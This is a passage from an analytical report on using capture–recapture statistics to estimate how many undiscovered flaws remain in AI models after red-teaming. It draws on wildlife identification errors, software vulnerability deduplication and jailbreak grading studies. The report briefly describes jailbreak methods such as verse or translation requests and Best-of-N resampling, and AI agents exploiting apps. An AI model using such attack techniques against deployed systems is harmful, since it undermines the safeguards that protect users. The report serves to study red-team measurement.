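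The simplest capture model reproduces both the true record's estimate and Observer 6's. It assumes that every cat has the same probability $p$ of appearing on each of the five occasions. The estimate is then the number of cats listed, $S$, divided by the probability that a cat appears at least once:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{S}{1-(1-p)^5}, \qquad p = \frac{\text{events}}{5\hat{N}}$$

In the true record, 16 cats account for 40 events. That makes $p$ about 0.48 and gives each cat a 96.3% chance of appearing at least once, so the estimated population is 16 / 0.963 = 16.6. Observer 6 excluded one event and assigned the other 39 to 20 cats. This lowers $p$ to 0.34 and the chance of appearing at least once to 87.7%, which raises the estimate to 20 / 0.877 = 22.8. The estimated number of cats that never appeared rises from 0.6 to 2.8, although the cameras had photographed every cat.

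The same errors change the Chao estimate more because it depends heavily on singletons. The estimate is 18 for the true record, about 27 for Observer 6 and about 16 for Observer 7.

Observer 2 set aside 12 of the 40 events and listed 15 cats, of which 13 were real and two were ghosts. That count was close to the true population of 16, but the resulting estimate of 23.9 was the worst of all. Setting events aside had removed many of the repeat sightings that indicate a survey is nearly complete, so eight of the 15 cats were singletons. A red-team reviewer who drops every ambiguous finding could cause a similar bias.

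The observers also doubted the wrong events. Four observers set aside each of the two most frequently excluded events, and the other four identified both correctly. But seven observers misclassified an event that only Observer 2 had set aside. If red-team reviewers are no better at knowing when they are wrong, they will miss many of their errors when asked to flag doubtful matches.

### From the zoo to the field

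The zoo experiment shows how often these eight observers made each kind of error on these photographs. Their task was easier than fieldwork in some ways, since every event was good enough to identify and every cat appeared at least once. But it was harder in that they didn't know where and when each picture was taken, as field biologists do.

To see how such errors would affect a real survey, Johansson and colleagues simulated one based on their own fieldwork in Mongolia, with 12 snow leopards, 16 sampling occasions and a 16% chance of photographing each animal on each occasion. They ran 1,000 simulations at each error rate. When 10% of classifications created a ghost, the estimate was 25% too high on average, but the 95% range included estimates 125% too high, so a single survey can be much further off than the average. The simulation assumes the error rate, so it doesn't show how common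 splitting is in Mongolia.

Outside researchers took the concern seriously but wanted more data. Fridolin Zimmermann, a biologist quoted in Scientific American's *Camera Traps May Overcount Snow Leopards and Other Vulnerable Species*, said that many species, and several populations of each, would need similar studies before anyone could draw firm conclusions about the accuracy of photo identification. The result is even weaker evidence of how often people make errors when sorting jailbreaks.

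### When different animals share a DNA tag

Biologists can also identify animals from DNA. In a separate review, Lukacs and Burnham (2005) describe the usual procedure. Researchers collect hair, feathers or dung at several points in time, read the DNA at several markers, and treat matching samples as coming from the same animal. A marker is a place in the DNA where members of a species differ. Each animal has two copies of each marker, one from each parent, and the copies come in several variants. The animal's combination of variants at all the tested markers is its genotype, which serves as a tag to identify it.

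As Lukacs and Burnham point out in their paper on genotyping error, a researcher using this tag can't tell whether a genotype seen for the first time comes from a new animal or from a mistake, whereas a band number that nobody issued must be a misreading.

With too few genetic markers, some animals have identical DNA profiles. An animal sampled for the first time can then be mistaken for a recapture because its profile matches one already on record. Mills, Citta and colleagues (2000) called this the shadow effect in *Estimating Animal Abundance Using Noninvasive DNA Sampling*. In this report's terms for red-team findings, it is a merging error.

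The chance of a lookalike depends on how varied the markers are. If the variants of one marker have frequencies $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ in the population, the probability that two unrelated animals match at that marker is

$$P = \sum_i x_i^4 + \sum_{i<j} (2x_i x_j)^2$$

The first sum covers animals with two copies of the same variant, and the second covers animals with two different variants. For three equally common variants, $P$ is about 0.18. If one variant has a frequency of 90% and the other two have 5% each, $P$ is 0.67, because most animals then have two copies of the common variant. When the markers vary independently, the probability of matching at all of them is the product of their $P$ values. In ten published studies of wild birds and mammals, Mills and colleagues found average values of $P$ per marker from 0.061 to 0.51. Three markers at 0.061 give a match probability of about 0.0002,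 and three at 0.51 give 0.13.

Their formulas for a two-sample survey show how shared genotypes affect the estimate. Suppose that 100 animals live in an area, 20 of them form ten pairs with matching genotypes, and each animal has a 50% chance of turning up in each sample. The population then has only 90 distinct genotypes. On average, each sample contains 47.5 of them and 25.6 appear in both samples, so the Lincoln–Petersen estimate is 47.5 × 47.5 / 25.6 ≈ 88.

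This is below even the number of genotypes. A genotype that two animals share has two chances of turning up, so it appears in 75% of samples instead of 50%. Some genotypes are easier to find than others, even though all the animals are equally easy to find. As with the easy and hard flaws described earlier, these unequal chances lower the estimate, adding to the loss from counting two animals as one. If the 20 animals share genotypes in groups of four, the estimate falls to 82.

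The standard error also falls, from about 14 without lookalikes to about 12 with ten pairs. Mills and colleagues were struck that the interval narrowed as the estimate got worse. They also found that the bias was largest relative to the standard error in the larger population with the higher capture probability, and warned that collecting more samples, the usual remedy, may not help.

Surveys with more than two samples gave some protection. Mills and colleagues simulated six sampling sessions and let standard software choose the model. When many animals shared genotypes, the software usually chose a model that allows for unequal capture chances, and the 95% intervals from that model included the true population size in all their simulations. With less sharing, it more often chose a model that assumes equal chances. As a result, moderate sharing could distort the estimates more than extensive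 sharing.

But Mills and colleagues could not say how a user would tell real differences in catchability from several animals sharing a tag. Red-team findings would have the same ambiguity. An entry that every team keeps finding might be one flaw that is easy to find, or several flaws that a coarse matching rule has merged.

### When one animal gets several DNA tags

The opposite error, counting one animal as two, comes from the laboratory. Hair and dung contain little DNA, often in poor condition, and a test may pick up only one of an animal's two variants at a marker. An animal with two different variants then seems to have two copies of one, so its genotype no longer matches the earlier record. McKelvey and Schwartz (2004), in *Genetic Errors Associated with Population Estimation Using Non-Invasive Molecular Tagging*, identify this failure, called allelic dropout, as the main source of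 genotyping errors that lead to misidentification.

In *Biases associated with population estimation using molecular tagging*, Waits and Leberg (2000) simulated both kinds of error. With seven to ten markers and a 5% chance of error at each, the estimates were often more than twice the true population. The bias was much smaller with a 0.5% chance of error.

A 5% error rate sounds too small to double an estimate, but it applies to every marker. With seven markers, the probability of reading a whole genotype correctly is $0.95^7$, or 70%. To recognise a recapture, the laboratory has to read the genotype correctly both times, which has a probability of $0.95^{14}$, or 49%. About half the true matches therefore go missing. By the formula for missed matches in a two-list survey, the estimate is then 1 / 0.49 ≈ 2.05 times the true number. With ten markers it is about 2.8 times. At 0.5% per marker,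 the same calculation makes the estimate only 7% to 11% too high. (It leaves out the cases in which the laboratory makes the same mistake twice, so that the samples still match.)

The most extreme figure comes from wolves in Yellowstone National Park. Creel, Spong and colleagues (2003), in *Population size estimation in Yellowstone wolves with error-prone noninvasive microsatellite genotypes*, examined how to estimate a wolf population from samples such as hair and faeces. In Lukacs and Burnham's summary, the level of error in the wolf data could produce an estimate about 5.5 times the true population. This figure describes how large the bias could become, not an estimate that someone actually made.

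*Detecting genotyping errors and describing American black bear movement in northern Idaho* reports that a computer search for errors in field samples from 2003 reduced the minimum number of bears from 187 to 146. The errors included both transcription and laboratory mistakes. If all the corrections were right, more than a fifth of the bears on the original list did not exist. Unlike the zoo experiment with cats, the study can't show whether the corrected count was right, because the true number of bears was unknown.

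### The trade-off between merging and splitting

Adding markers makes lookalikes rarer and misread genotypes more common. Both effects can be calculated from the figures above. The table assumes that two animals match at any one marker with a probability of 0.31, the average for the less varied populations that Mills and colleagues surveyed. It uses the two error rates from Waits and Leberg's simulations and counts a recapture only if the two genotypes are identical.

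| Markers | Lookalike pairs expected among 100 animals | Recaptures missed at 5% error per marker | Recaptures missed at 0.5% error per marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 147 | 26% | 3% |
| 5 | 14 | 40% | 5% |
| 7 | 1.4 | 51% | 7% |
| 10 | 0.04 | 64% | 10% |

Going from three markers to seven removes 99% of the lookalike pairs. Adding three more removes the last one or two but raises the share of missed recaptures by a quarter or more. Mills and colleagues likewise concluded that seven or more independent markers would probably keep the shadow effect small. Waits and Leberg advised researchers to use only the highly varied markers they need to tell individuals apart.

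Larger populations require more markers because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of animals. A population of 1,000 contains 499,500 pairs. Seven of these markers would leave about 137 lookalike pairs among them, compared with one or two among 100 animals. Waits and Leberg also found that the downward bias grew with the population. They report an underestimate of at least 5% for 1,000 animals once the match probability reached 0.00000014. Chance matches between unrelated animals do not easily explain that threshold, since 1,000 animals would average less than a tenth of one lookalike pair at that probability. The direction of their result is therefore more reliable than the exact figure.

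The best balance also depends on the cost of testing. Sanderlin (2009), studying black bears in Georgia, observed that nobody had quantified the tradeoff between accepting some error and testing more markers, and set out to measure the error rate with samples from known bears. Accepting a match despite one or two differing markers can prevent some missed recaptures, but it requires enough markers to tell different animals apart.

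Extra detail may become harmful sooner with red-team findings than with animal markers. An animal's markers are the same in every sample, so any difference between two samples from one animal is a mistake. Two attacks that exploit the same flaw, however, can differ in topic, language and length without any error. Suppose a reviewer describes each finding by five attributes, and two findings of the same flaw agree on any one of them 90% of the time. If the attributes are independent, only 59% of true matches agree on all five. Requiring full agreement would then inflate the estimated total by a factor of about 1.7, even if the reviewer recorded every attribute correctly.

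### Counting tags instead of animals

Lukacs and Burnham explain both kinds of bias by noting that a DNA-based survey estimates the number of genotypes in the population, not the number of animals. Laboratory errors that create extra genotypes make the estimate too high, and animals that share a genotype make it too low.

The estimate may not even count genotypes accurately. In the example with ten lookalike pairs, it was 88 when there were 90 genotypes and 100 animals. Laboratory errors cause a different problem because they leave no fixed number of genotypes to estimate. Six markers with three variants each allow 46,656 genotypes, so a laboratory that keeps making mistakes can continue to record new genotypes long after it has sampled every animal.

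For red teams, capture–recapture therefore estimates how many separate entries a matching rule would create. The formula can't show whether each entry corresponds to one flaw, so someone has to examine the entries.

### Whether red-team reviewers would also split more than they merge

Splitting was the main error in the snow leopard experiment, and it caused the largest biases in the DNA studies. Several of the reasons for this are specific to animals, so splitting may not be the main error in matching red-team findings. If it were, estimates of undiscovered flaws would tend to be too high, which is the safer direction for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

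Each snow leopard has a unique pattern of spots. Although 739 of the 780 possible pairs of events showed two different animals, the observers rarely merged them, probably because two cats seldom look alike, while one cat can look like two when the angle or the light changes. Flaws may not be so distinct. In the bookshop example, the limerick and the Welsh translation produced the same output, which named the gardener. A reviewer who matches findings by their outputs would be more likely to merge flaws than to split them, like a laboratory that uses too few genetic markers to tell animals apart.

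The proportion of repeat sightings also matters. In the zoo experiment, 12 of the 16 cats appeared in more than one event, so 36 of the 40 events came from cats that an observer could mistakenly split into two or more. Nearly all outright merges happened to the four cats that appeared only once. In the two-team example, by contrast, only 12 of the 58 flaws are on both lists, so a reviewer can miss at most 12 true matches but could falsely match any of 1,188 pairs.

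The type of error also depends on whether any labels are unused. When a laboratory misreads a genotype, the result almost always matches no real animal and creates a ghost, because 100 animals have only a tiny fraction of the 46,656 possible genotypes. Suppose instead that a reviewer files findings under a fixed taxonomy of 20 failure types, and the teams have already found examples of all 20. A misfiled finding can't create a ghost, because no labels are unused. It becomes a shifting error or, if it was the only finding of its type, a merging error. Splitting is a much greater risk when the reviewer can open a new entry at any time, as the snow leopard observers could.

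The estimate also depends on what reviewers do when they are unsure. Scientific American also quoted Tanya Rosen, a big cat specialist at the United Nations Environment Programme, who thought that her own camera surveys over 12 years had undercounted snow leopards. When she and her colleagues were uncertain about a cat, they did not record it as a new individual. Nobody has checked this against a known population, but the logic is sound, because treating every doubtful cat as one already on the list causes a merging error whenever the cat is actually new. A red-team reviewer faces the same choice with two similar prompts. The rules "same unless clearly different" and "different unless clearly the same" both sound cautious, but they bias the estimate in opposite directions.

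DNA laboratories also seem to repeat their mistakes fairly rarely. Lukacs and Burnham cite a study by Paetkau in which about 15% of misread samples came from an animal that the laboratory had misread in the same way before. A program that compares the wording of prompts may repeat its mistakes more often.

Finally, jailbreaks are often related because attackers copy and adapt each other's prompts. Attacks on different flaws can therefore share a template, much as siblings share genetic markers. The formula for DNA matches assumes that animals are unrelated, and *Estimating the probability of identity among genotypes in natural populations* warns that such calculations are probably inaccurate for many wild populations because of their internal structure. Mills and colleagues mention an unpublished analysis of wolves and bears in which social structure made the real match probability up to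 a thousand times higher than the formula predicted. Similarly, a reviewer who estimates the risk of false matches from randomly chosen prompts could greatly underestimate it for prompts with a common origin.

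## Repeated searches for software vulnerabilities

Software developers can test whether two findings reveal the same flaw by repairing the program and seeing which of the reported attacks still work. This is a firmer test than biologists have when they doubt that two photographs show the same snow leopard, because they can only look at the photographs again. Several studies from 2026 apply the repair test, or something close to it, to AI systems that searched the same code many times.

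### The common-repair test

Under the common-repair test, two findings count as the same flaw if one repair fixes both. Suppose one tester crashes a photo viewer with a very wide image and another crashes it with a very tall one. The testers found one flaw if a single check on image size stops both crashes, but two if the developers have to correct the width and height calculations separately.

The CVE programme, which issues identification numbers for publicly known vulnerabilities, counts in a similar way. Under its rules, vulnerabilities get separate numbers when developers could fix each one independently. A mistake in a library used by a hundred products normally gets one number, while the same mistake made separately in two programs gets two.

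Someone still has to decide what counts as one repair, as Spring objected. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) used AI models to search a real program that passes requests on to language-model providers. One flaw let a user make the program send a request, along with the provider's secret credentials, to a server of the user's choice. An old route skipped the check on destinations, the check covered only one spelling of a field name, and the program followed redirects automatically. The recommended repair was to check the destination at a single point just before the request goes out and to turn off automatic redirects. Galea Curmi and Wilde counted one flaw, but a developer who closed each of these gaps separately could reasonably count three.

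Repairs can cause two kinds of matching error. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of AI vulnerability research, cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability. An attack that still works after an incomplete fix can be miscounted as a new flaw, which is a splitting error. A merging error, in which several flaws are counted as one, can happen when one patch repairs them all, as Geer noted.

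A repair can also seem to work for the wrong reason. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) describe an automated system that finds and patches vulnerabilities. To pass their test, a patch must stop the attack, and the attack must succeed again after they remove the patch. The second step rules out a broken test environment as the reason the attack failed. But a patch that simply disabled the vulnerable feature would also pass, and it might stop attacks on several unrelated flaws.

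Judgements about whether two findings match also affect disclosure policy. Researchers who find a vulnerability commonly give the developer 90 days to fix it before they publish the details, on the assumption that nobody else is likely to find it in the meantime. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held, unpatched vulnerabilities each year. A rediscovery is a match between two findings, so missed matches would make rediscovery look rarer than it is.

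### Crash groups compared with patches

The common-repair test is slow, so researchers who use fuzzing have usually relied on automatic substitutes. A fuzzer can produce thousands of inputs that crash a program. One substitute groups these crashes by the route each input takes through the code, and counts a crash with a new route as new. Another groups them by stack trace, the chain of functions that was running when the program crashed.

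Klees and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, compared grouping crashes by route and by stack trace with grouping them by the patch that fixed them. They fuzzed an old version of a small program, applied its later patches, and recorded which patch stopped each input from causing a crash. Grouping by route had labelled 57,142 crashing inputs as unique, but nine patches fixed them all. Grouping by stack trace came much closer to the right number but still split single bugs into several groups. It also sometimes merged different bugs because their crashes had the same trace.

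Nearly every entry based on routes was therefore a ghost, so an estimate of undiscovered flaws made from them would have been useless.

### Replaying exploits on patched software

*MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the common-repair test to attacks by AI agents. Five coding agents attacked 13 Android apps, submitting one exploit (a program that carries out the attack) per run. Hidden probes then checked for violations of the app's security rules. One probe checked whether the attack had changed the phone's location recorded by a home-automation server.

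The probes alone could not identify the flaws, because one flaw could trigger several probes and different flaws could trigger the same one. Zhang and colleagues therefore replayed each successful exploit on a vulnerable version of the app and on a patched version. If the effect disappeared on the patched version, they attributed the exploit to the flaw that the patch repaired.

The agents triggered 34 different probes in 124 successful runs, but the replays traced those probes to only 19 flaws. Treating each probe as a flaw would have made the count 79% too high.

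The results also allow a rough check of the two-team estimate. The agents found 12 flaws using only the app and 17 when they also had the source code. Ten flaws were on both lists, so the agents found 19 distinct flaws in total. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate is 12 × 17 / 10 ≈ 20, which suggests that only one or two flaws remained undiscovered. But Zhang and colleagues had a reference list of 24 flaws, so the agents had missed at least five.

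The replays make matching errors an unlikely explanation for this. A likelier explanation is that some flaws were much easier to find than others. Three flaws accounted for 57 of the 124 successful runs, and an agent that could submit only one exploit had little reason to keep looking for a harder flaw. The same five agents also produced both lists, so the searches weren't independent.

### Twenty-four AI configurations and one codebase

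Galea Curmi and Wilde faced a larger matching problem. They gave 24 combinations of AI model and agent software the same task on the same 150 source files, and ran each combination twice. The program's vulnerabilities were not public at the time, so the models were less likely to be recalling published reports.

Matching began with each model reviewing its own findings and discarding those it no longer believed. Its instructions were to treat two findings as duplicates only if they described the same vulnerability at the same place in the same file. The researchers then split any report that covered several problems, and used the file, line, title and description to search a master list for possible matches. In a separate step, each report was assigned to an existing entry or proposed as a new one.

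AI reviewers examined entries with disputed boundaries, and checks against the source code settled the remaining conflicts, such as whether an entry was a security flaw or an ordinary bug. The researchers also audited the whole list for missed splits and merges. Each run received at most one credit per entry, so a model could not raise its score by reporting the same flaw twice. Galea Curmi and Wilde call this matching the hardest part of scaling the study.

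The final list contained 265 security flaws, which the paper calls root causes, and 511 ordinary bugs that at least one of the 48 runs had found. The total of 265 still depends on how the reviewers counted repairs. For example, 55 of these flaws are in the same broad category as the misdirected requests described above. If one central check would fix several of them, a reviewer could reasonably count those as one flaw and reach a smaller total.

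One of the audits gives an idea of how many ghosts such a process can create. Galea Curmi and Wilde re-examined 1,350 reports that the models had discarded after reviewing their own work. Review and testing left 84 candidate groups of findings, which the researchers compared with the full list under what they call a one-fix rule, presumably the common-repair test. The comparison produced only 27 new entries, and the other findings repeated 55 existing ones. If the researchers had added all 84 groups as new flaws, roughly two thirds of the additions would have been ghosts.

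Galea Curmi and Wilde accepted a new entry only after a successful attack or reproduction. That is good evidence that a flaw is real, but it would not have caught duplicate entries, because a second record of a real flaw passes the same test.

Even after matching, two runs of the same configuration overlapped only partly. The number of flaws found in both runs, divided by the number found in either, ranged from 0.35 to 0.83. The table shows four of the configurations, with a Lincoln–Petersen estimate calculated from the published counts.

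| Configuration | First run | Second run | Overlap | Found in either run | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 127 | 115 | 82 | 160 | 178 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105 | 106 | 81 | 130 | 137 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67 | 86 | 48 | 105 | 120 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 19 | 23 | 19 | 23 | 23 |

The estimate for GLM-5.3 is the highest of the 24, but it is far below the 265 flaws that the configurations found in total. Gemma's result is the most misleading. Its second run found every flaw from its first, so the formula gives an estimate of zero remaining flaws, although the other models found 242 more. A model that can't recognise a certain kind of flaw will miss it in both runs, and the overlap between the runs doesn't show that anything was missed.

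Matching errors could have hidden this problem. If the reviewers had missed 27 of GLM-5.3's 82 matches, about a third, its estimate would have been 127 × 115 / 55 ≈ 266. That is almost exactly the number of known flaws, so the estimate would have looked accurate.

### Ten identical scans of Pillow

Wu and colleagues ran a repeated search in which matching findings between runs was almost automatic. Their system looks for code that resembles past vulnerabilities. In an old version of Pillow, a Python library for handling images, it flagged 8,115 suspicious locations, and a small language model classified each one as a bug or not. Wu and colleagues repeated the classification step ten times with the same model and settings. Every finding was a location on a fixed list, so differences in wording could not cause one location to be counted as two.

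Each of the ten runs reported between 125 and 147 locations, and together they reported 243 distinct ones. Of these, 56 appeared in all ten runs and 55 in only one. In 1,087 cases, a run left out a location that another run had reported. In 1,061 of those cases, the model had examined the location and classified it as a false alarm. A model can therefore judge the same code differently from run to run, so unstable findings don't prove that the matching was bad.

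Wu and colleagues estimated that the system would eventually report about 302 locations. This is a Chao estimate, in a version for repeated surveys that multiplies the added term by 9/10 when there are ten runs. The text doesn't state how many locations appeared exactly twice, but 23 is the only whole number that gives 302 in this formula:

$$243 + \frac{9}{10} \times \frac{55^2}{2 \times 23} \approx 302$$

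We can use the number 23 to calculate how splitting errors would affect the estimate. Suppose 20 of the 55 singletons were ghosts, each with the same underlying cause as a location the runs had reported many times. Removing them leaves 223 flaws and 35 singletons. The estimated total falls to 247, and the estimated number still unseen falls from 59 to 24. The table compares this with two other ways the same 20 singletons could be duplicates.

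| What the 20 singletons are | Distinct flaws | Seen once | Seen twice | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 separate flaws | 243 | 55 | 23 | 302 |
| Ghosts of 20 often-seen findings | 223 | 35 | 23 | 247 |
| Ten flaws, each reported at two locations in one run | 233 | 45 | 23 | 273 |
| Ten flaws, each reported at one location in one run and another in a second run | 233 | 35 | 33 | 250 |

These cases are hypothetical because nobody has checked which locations share a repair. There is some indirect evidence that the findings come in clusters. The model judged locations in small batches, each covering one type of mistake in one file. The verdict switched between "bug" and "false alarm" for 509 locations, but these fell in only 153 of the 1,345 batches, and locations in the same batch tended to switch together. Wu and colleagues infer that the model partly makes one decision for the whole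 batch. Some of these locations may also share a cause and need only one repair.

Matching by location can cause merging errors too. In a separate scan of WordPress, a system for building websites, five reports of one type of vulnerability pointed to the same line of one file. The database stored them as one record, so Wu and colleagues corrected the total from 14 to 18.

The number of findings in each Pillow run also depended on the unit counted. In the first run, the model gave 246 "bug" verdicts, which the researchers reduced to 138 distinct locations. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) recommends that AI vulnerability searches publish the raw and deduplicated counts separately. Publishing both would at least show how much a total depends on the matching rule.

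Even with perfect matching, 302 would not be an estimate of the number of vulnerabilities in Pillow, as Wu and colleagues say. They did not test whether the reported bugs were real. They also knew of 21 vulnerabilities that came to light after the version they scanned. Only five of these were among the 8,115 locations, and the ten runs found four of the five. The other 16 could not have appeared in any run, so the Chao estimate can't account for them.

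### Snyk's signatures

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) reports even less stable findings, but its matching rule could explain part of the instability. The researchers ran five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models on ten small JavaScript projects, five times each, and compared the results with 44 reference findings from Snyk's own code scanner.

For findings outside the reference set, two reports from the same configuration matched only if they agreed on vulnerability type, file and line. This rule gave 161 distinct findings, of which 80 appeared in one of the five runs and only 22 in all five. For findings in the reference set, only the type had to agree. There were 158 of these, and 134 appeared in all five runs.

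Tal and colleagues conclude that the models find known vulnerabilities reliably and that their extra reports are much noisier. They may well be right, but they use a strict matching rule for the extra reports and a lenient one for the others. The strict rule can count one finding more than once when a model reports it at a different line, and the lenient rule can count two vulnerabilities of the same type as one.

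In one of the test projects, a model could reasonably give either of two line numbers for the same finding. The first line builds a database query from the user's input, and the next passes the query to a function that appears to run it. All 25 model runs reported this as SQL injection, a vulnerability that lets an attacker alter database commands, but it was a false alarm because the function only prints the query. If a model chose the first line in four runs and the second in one, the signature rule would record two findings, one of them a singleton.

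The published counts don't show how often this happened. If 40 of the 80 singletons were duplicates of findings that appeared in two or more runs, there would be 121 distinct findings, and 33% of them would be singletons instead of 50%. If all 80 singletons were 40 pairs, with each pair describing one vulnerability at two different lines in two runs, there would be no singletons. Splitting could therefore account for anything from none of the singletons to all of them.

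The truth is probably somewhere in between. The Pillow scans used exact location matching and still had 55 singletons among 243 findings. Tal and colleagues could narrow the range by applying the strict rule to both sets of findings, or by checking the 80 singletons against the code. They acknowledge that a different definition of a match would change the percentages.

Snyk also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells the scanner that produced the reference set, and Tal and colleagues recommend using such a scanner alongside AI review. They acknowledge that the scanner's perfect score is circular and does not measure its accuracy. In one case they report, all 25 model runs found what was probably a real vulnerability that the scanner had missed.

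### Matching reports by program and by language model

Checking every pair of reports by hand takes too long in a large study, so researchers have tried to automate the matching. The simplest method uses the location in the code. When Wu and colleagues compared several AI systems on wolfSSL, an encryption library, they counted a report as finding a known vulnerability if it named the same file and function as the fix. This automated check agreed with human judgements in 59 of 63 cases (93.7%). At least two of the four disagreements were false matches.

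An agreement rate doesn't show how many true matches the program missed, because many of the 63 cases may have been obvious mismatches. Wu and colleagues also point out that a function is a coarser unit than a root cause. Two flaws in one function would count as one under this rule.

A language model can compare descriptions instead of locations. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the security company Ethiack, used this method in *From Controlled to the Wild* to score AI agents that try to break into web applications. Security researchers first listed 108 vulnerabilities in three practice applications. A language model then compared each of an agent's findings with every listed vulnerability in the same application. The model was told that the same vulnerability might be described differently and that it should not rely only on wording.

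The model could link a finding to several entries. A second program then paired findings with entries one to one, choosing the pairing that produced the most matches. Any finding that had a possible match but was left unpaired counted as a duplicate.

Conde and colleagues tested the method on 50 findings that experts had already labelled. Half matched entries on the list, and half were false reports. GPT 5.4 Mini, the language model they chose, averaged about one error per 50 findings over three runs. The error was labelling a correct finding as a duplicate.

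The test showed that the method can match a report to a prepared description with an error rate of about 2%, which is encouraging. However, the 25 correct findings all matched different entries, so the test did not show whether the method can recognize two reports of the same flaw, which is the hardest part of the problem for capture–recapture.

The one-to-one step could also turn a repeated finding into a false discovery. Suppose a website's login page and password-reset page both reveal whether a username exists, and each needs its own fix. An agent finds only the login problem but reports it twice in different words. If the language model links both reports to both entries, the program will pair one report with each entry, because that gives the most matches. The agent then gets credit for a flaw it never found. Conde and colleagues recommend that experts periodically review entries that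 are repeatedly linked to several findings, which could catch some of these cases.

Pooling three runs of one of the agents markedly lowered precision because false reports accumulated faster than real discoveries. In a capture–recapture estimate, a false report that appears only once has the same effect as a ghost.

A prepared list makes matching easier because someone has already decided what counts as one flaw and described it carefully. Two red teams looking for unknown flaws have no such list, so a language model would have to compare their reports directly. Since both reports would describe the flaws incompletely, the model's error rate would probably be higher than in Conde and colleagues' test.

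## Matching red-team findings by what the model did

A jailbreak report includes the model's output, but rarely a line number to compare or a patched model on which to replay the attack. The simplest matching rule is therefore that two findings reveal the same flaw if the model did the same prohibited thing in both. Under this rule, the limerick and the Welsh translation in the bookshop example reveal the same flaw.

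### How broadly to describe an output

This method needs a rule for how much two outputs can differ and still count as the same behaviour. Suppose the bookshop sells 1,000 detective novels and its chatbot's only weakness is that it answers any request written in verse. Team A uses verse to get the endings of 40 novels picked at random, and team B does the same for 30. On average, 1.2 novels will be on both lists. If the rule counts each novel's ending as a separate flaw, the estimate is 40 × 30 / 1.2 = 1,000 flaws, which is the number of novels in the shop, even though the chatbot has only one flaw.

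A broad rule has the opposite effect. In the earlier two-team example, 42 flaws remained undiscovered. Suppose a reviewer sorts all the flaws the teams found into ten categories of harm, such as fraud and malware, and both lists include all ten. The estimated total is then 10 × 10 / 10 = 10, which leaves nothing to find. The 42 undiscovered flaws still exist, but each produces a kind of harm already on both lists.

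If the aim is to count underlying weaknesses, the rule based on novels causes splitting errors and the rule based on categories causes merging errors.

### Findings with no flaw behind them

Matching by output also requires judging whether the output was harmful. Red teams that try thousands of prompts usually leave this to a grader, often another language model. When the grader marks a harmless reply as harmful, it creates a finding that doesn't correspond to any flaw.

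*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that this can happen often. The researchers attacked four open models with five methods and kept the outputs that an automatic grader scored as harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these outputs from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The paper reports 1,437 harmful outputs and 5,205 harmless ones, but swaps their percentages. The counts are probably right, because the paper also says that each higher score was less common than the one below it. The two harmless scores must therefore make up at least 40% of the total, which rules out the printed 22%.

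On that reading, the grader was wrong about 78% of the outputs it had marked as harmful. The human standard wasn't especially strict, since an attempt to comply counted as harmful even if the instructions wouldn't have worked. But the sample includes attacks that tend to select outputs the grader wrongly marks as harmful. One of them, Best-of-N, tries a request up to 10,000 times and keeps the output a grader rates most likely to be harmful. So the error rate for ordinary red-team findings could be much lower.

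Even an accurate grader can produce mostly false findings when real failures are rare. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives the formula for the expected share of outputs that a grader marks as successful attacks:

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1-\alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR is the share of harmful outputs that the grader catches, and FPR is the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. Suppose 1% of outputs are harmful, and the grader catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 outputs, it will flag 90 harmful ones and 198 harmless ones. More than two thirds of the findings are then false, even though the grader classifies about 98% of outputs correctly.

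Like duplicate entries, false findings usually raise the two-team estimate. If each team's list gains five false findings and none of them match, the estimate rises from 100 to 45 × 35 / 12 ≈ 131. But graders can repeat their mistakes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* cites a report that two different graders often misjudged Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely as harmful. If both teams use the same grader, the same false finding can appear on both lists. If three of the five match, the overlap is 15 and the estimate is 105, close to the true total. However, the lists together contain seven flaws that don't exist, and three look well established because both teams reported them.

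### Flaws that fail to reappear

A real flaw can also seem to disappear, because language models choose their words partly at random, to a degree set by a number called the temperature. The same prompt can therefore work once and fail the next time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small models, 20 times each, with different temperatures and random seeds. The verdict changed between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single reply matched the verdict from many samples 92.5% of the time.

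Some of these changes came from the grader. With the temperature at zero, where replies should hardly vary, the verdict on one model's replies changed for 81 requests, and Larsen attributes at least nine of those changes to the grader alone. The requests contained no jailbreaks, so the figures may not apply to red-team findings.

Missing a flaw because the model's outputs vary is not a matching error. If a flaw produces a bad output one time in five, a team that tests for it once has a 20% chance of seeing it, and a team that tests for it 20 times has a 99% chance. Capture–recapture allows for missed flaws, but the problem of unequal chances returns when some flaws produce bad outputs more reliably than others.

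Randomness in the model's responses causes matching errors when a reviewer replays attacks to decide whether two findings match. For example, a reviewer who suspects that A and B found the same flaw might retry B's prompt, get a refusal, and record two flaws. If this happens to 40% of the true matches, the overlap falls from 12 to 7.2 and the estimated total number of flaws rises from 100 to 167.

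Removing every finding that fails a replay from its team's list would be safer. If each finding has a 60% chance of passing, the lists shrink to 24 and 18 flaws on average, the overlap falls to 12 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 4.3, and the estimate is still about 100. But this works only if all flaws are equally likely to reappear. If half of them always reappear and the other half reappear one time in five, the average is still 60%, but the overlap is about 6.2 and the estimate falls to 69.

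### DEF CON's search for systematic flaws

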